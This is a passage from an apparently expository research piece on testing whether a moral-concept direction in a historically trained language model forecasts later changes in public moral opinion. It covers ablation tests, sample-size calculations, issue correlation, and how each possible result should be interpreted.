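The forecasts so far come only from the feature's scores. The researchers also get forecasts from the whole network by giving it an unfinished sentence about what most people will think of a practice in fifty years and comparing the probabilities it assigns to "right" and "wrong" as the ending. They then remove the feature's direction from the network's activity and repeat the test.

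| What the researchers remove | Network's correct directions, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 |
| A random direction | 45 |
| The etiquette direction | 44 |
| The moral direction | 35 |

Removing the moral direction reduces the network's correct forecasts by 11, while removing the others reduces them by one or two. The network should still do as well as before on unrelated tasks, such as Underwood and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank questions. If it does, its forecasts depended on the moral feature. A real test may well give a less clear result, because Liga and colleagues found that removing a direction specific to moral words barely affected most networks' moral preferences.

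### How many issues are enough?

Getting 40 directions right out of 60 is better than guessing. If each forecast were a coin flip, a result at least that far from 30, in either direction, would occur only about 1.3% of the time. Beating a good rival is much harder. The 2021 forecasts from argument advantage got 68% of directions right, so suppose the rival's true accuracy is 68% and the feature's is 80%. The number of independent issues needed to tell them apart is

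n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the rival's accuracy and p₁ the feature's. The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the usual error rates, a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there and a 20% chance of missing one that is. With these figures,

n = [(1.96 × 0.466 + 0.84 × 0.4) / 0.12]² ≈ 109

| Rival's accuracy | Independent issues needed if the feature's accuracy is 80% |
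|---|---|
| 50% | about 20 |
| 60% | about 43 |
| 68% | about 109 |
| 75% | about 560 |

With only 60 issues, a feature whose true accuracy was 80% would pass the test against a 68% rival less than half the time. A failure to beat argument advantage would therefore be weak evidence against the feature.

Even 109 is optimistic, because 68% is itself an estimate. Strimling and colleagues based it on only 60 opinions, so the method's true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 56% to 79%. A better test would run both forecasts on the same issues and compare them where they disagree. Suppose that, in the invented results, the moral feature alone is right on 12 issues and argument advantage alone on 5. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in seven, so 48 against 41 is not convincing. If they kept disagreeing at the same rate, it would take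 about 160 independent issues to show which is better.

Related issues count for fewer because they tend to move together. A forecaster who guesses correctly that divorce will become more acceptable will probably be right about sex before marriage and unmarried couples living together as well. These are three correct forecasts but not three separate pieces of luck. A common approximation is

effective number = number of issues / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

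where m is the average number of issues in a theme and r is the correlation between results within a theme. Strimling and colleagues' 60 opinions fell into 21 themes, so m is about 2.9. If r is 0.5, the 60 opinions are worth only about 31 independent ones. Getting two thirds of them right would then happen by luck about 6% of the time instead of 1.3%, and it would take about 210 issues to do the work of 109.

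It would be hard to find that many. Many of Yakura and colleagues' 420 wordings are not about morality. Models with other cutoffs would help a little. Kocur mentions ChronoGPT, which has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and the surveys for those years are much better than the early Gallup polls. But opinion has had less time to change since 1999, and many of the issues, such as abortion and the death penalty, would be the same. Other countries would add data, but they influence one another, so their results aren't fully independent either.

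### What each result would support

| Result | What researchers could conclude |
|---|---|
| The moral feature does no better than the shuffled one | There is no sign that it forecasts moral change |
| It beats the shuffled feature but not the text trend or the reformers | It may have picked up a movement that was already visible in 1930 |
| It beats those two but not argument advantage | It predicts opinion, perhaps by responding to what persuades people |
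| It beats every rival, but the etiquette feature does as well | It predicts opinion, but not because it is a moral feature |
| It beats every rival and control, but removing it changes nothing | The network contains a useful moral signal that its forecasts don't rely on |
| It beats every rival and control, and removing it lowers accuracy | A moral concept in the network predicts opinion |
| The same happens in societies with separate histories, and the feature also predicts facts such as flight from plantations | The success is best explained by a property that opinion responds to |

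The first result would be the hardest to interpret. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and Liu's three comparison models had about 0.3 billion each, so a failure might only mean that the network was too small to form a good moral concept. Researchers could check this with Levine and colleagues' twin of talkie, which was trained on the modern web. If they fit a feature to the twin with present-day labels and that feature fails to match even present opinion of the 60 practices, the network or the method is too weak, and the failed forecasts are not evidence about moral concepts.

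The last two rows differ greatly, because a concept could pass every test in the second-last row by responding to whatever people find convincing in a given culture. An earlier cutoff could help to show whether it was doing this. For instance, a feature fixed in 1900 that forecast the spread of compulsory sterilisation would be tracking what persuades people. If it instead scored sterilisation as very wrong while reformers were beginning to recommend it, it would have missed the short-term change but anticipated the later reversal. One such case could be luck, and choosing it today involves hindsight, so researchers would need many causes that were popular for a time and then collapsed.

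Even the last row refers only to "a property", because the test cannot determine what to call it. A realist could call it wrongness, a sociologist a source of grievance, and an expressivist something people come to disapprove of. All three would make the same forecasts for the 60 practices, so adding more practices would not show which of them is right.
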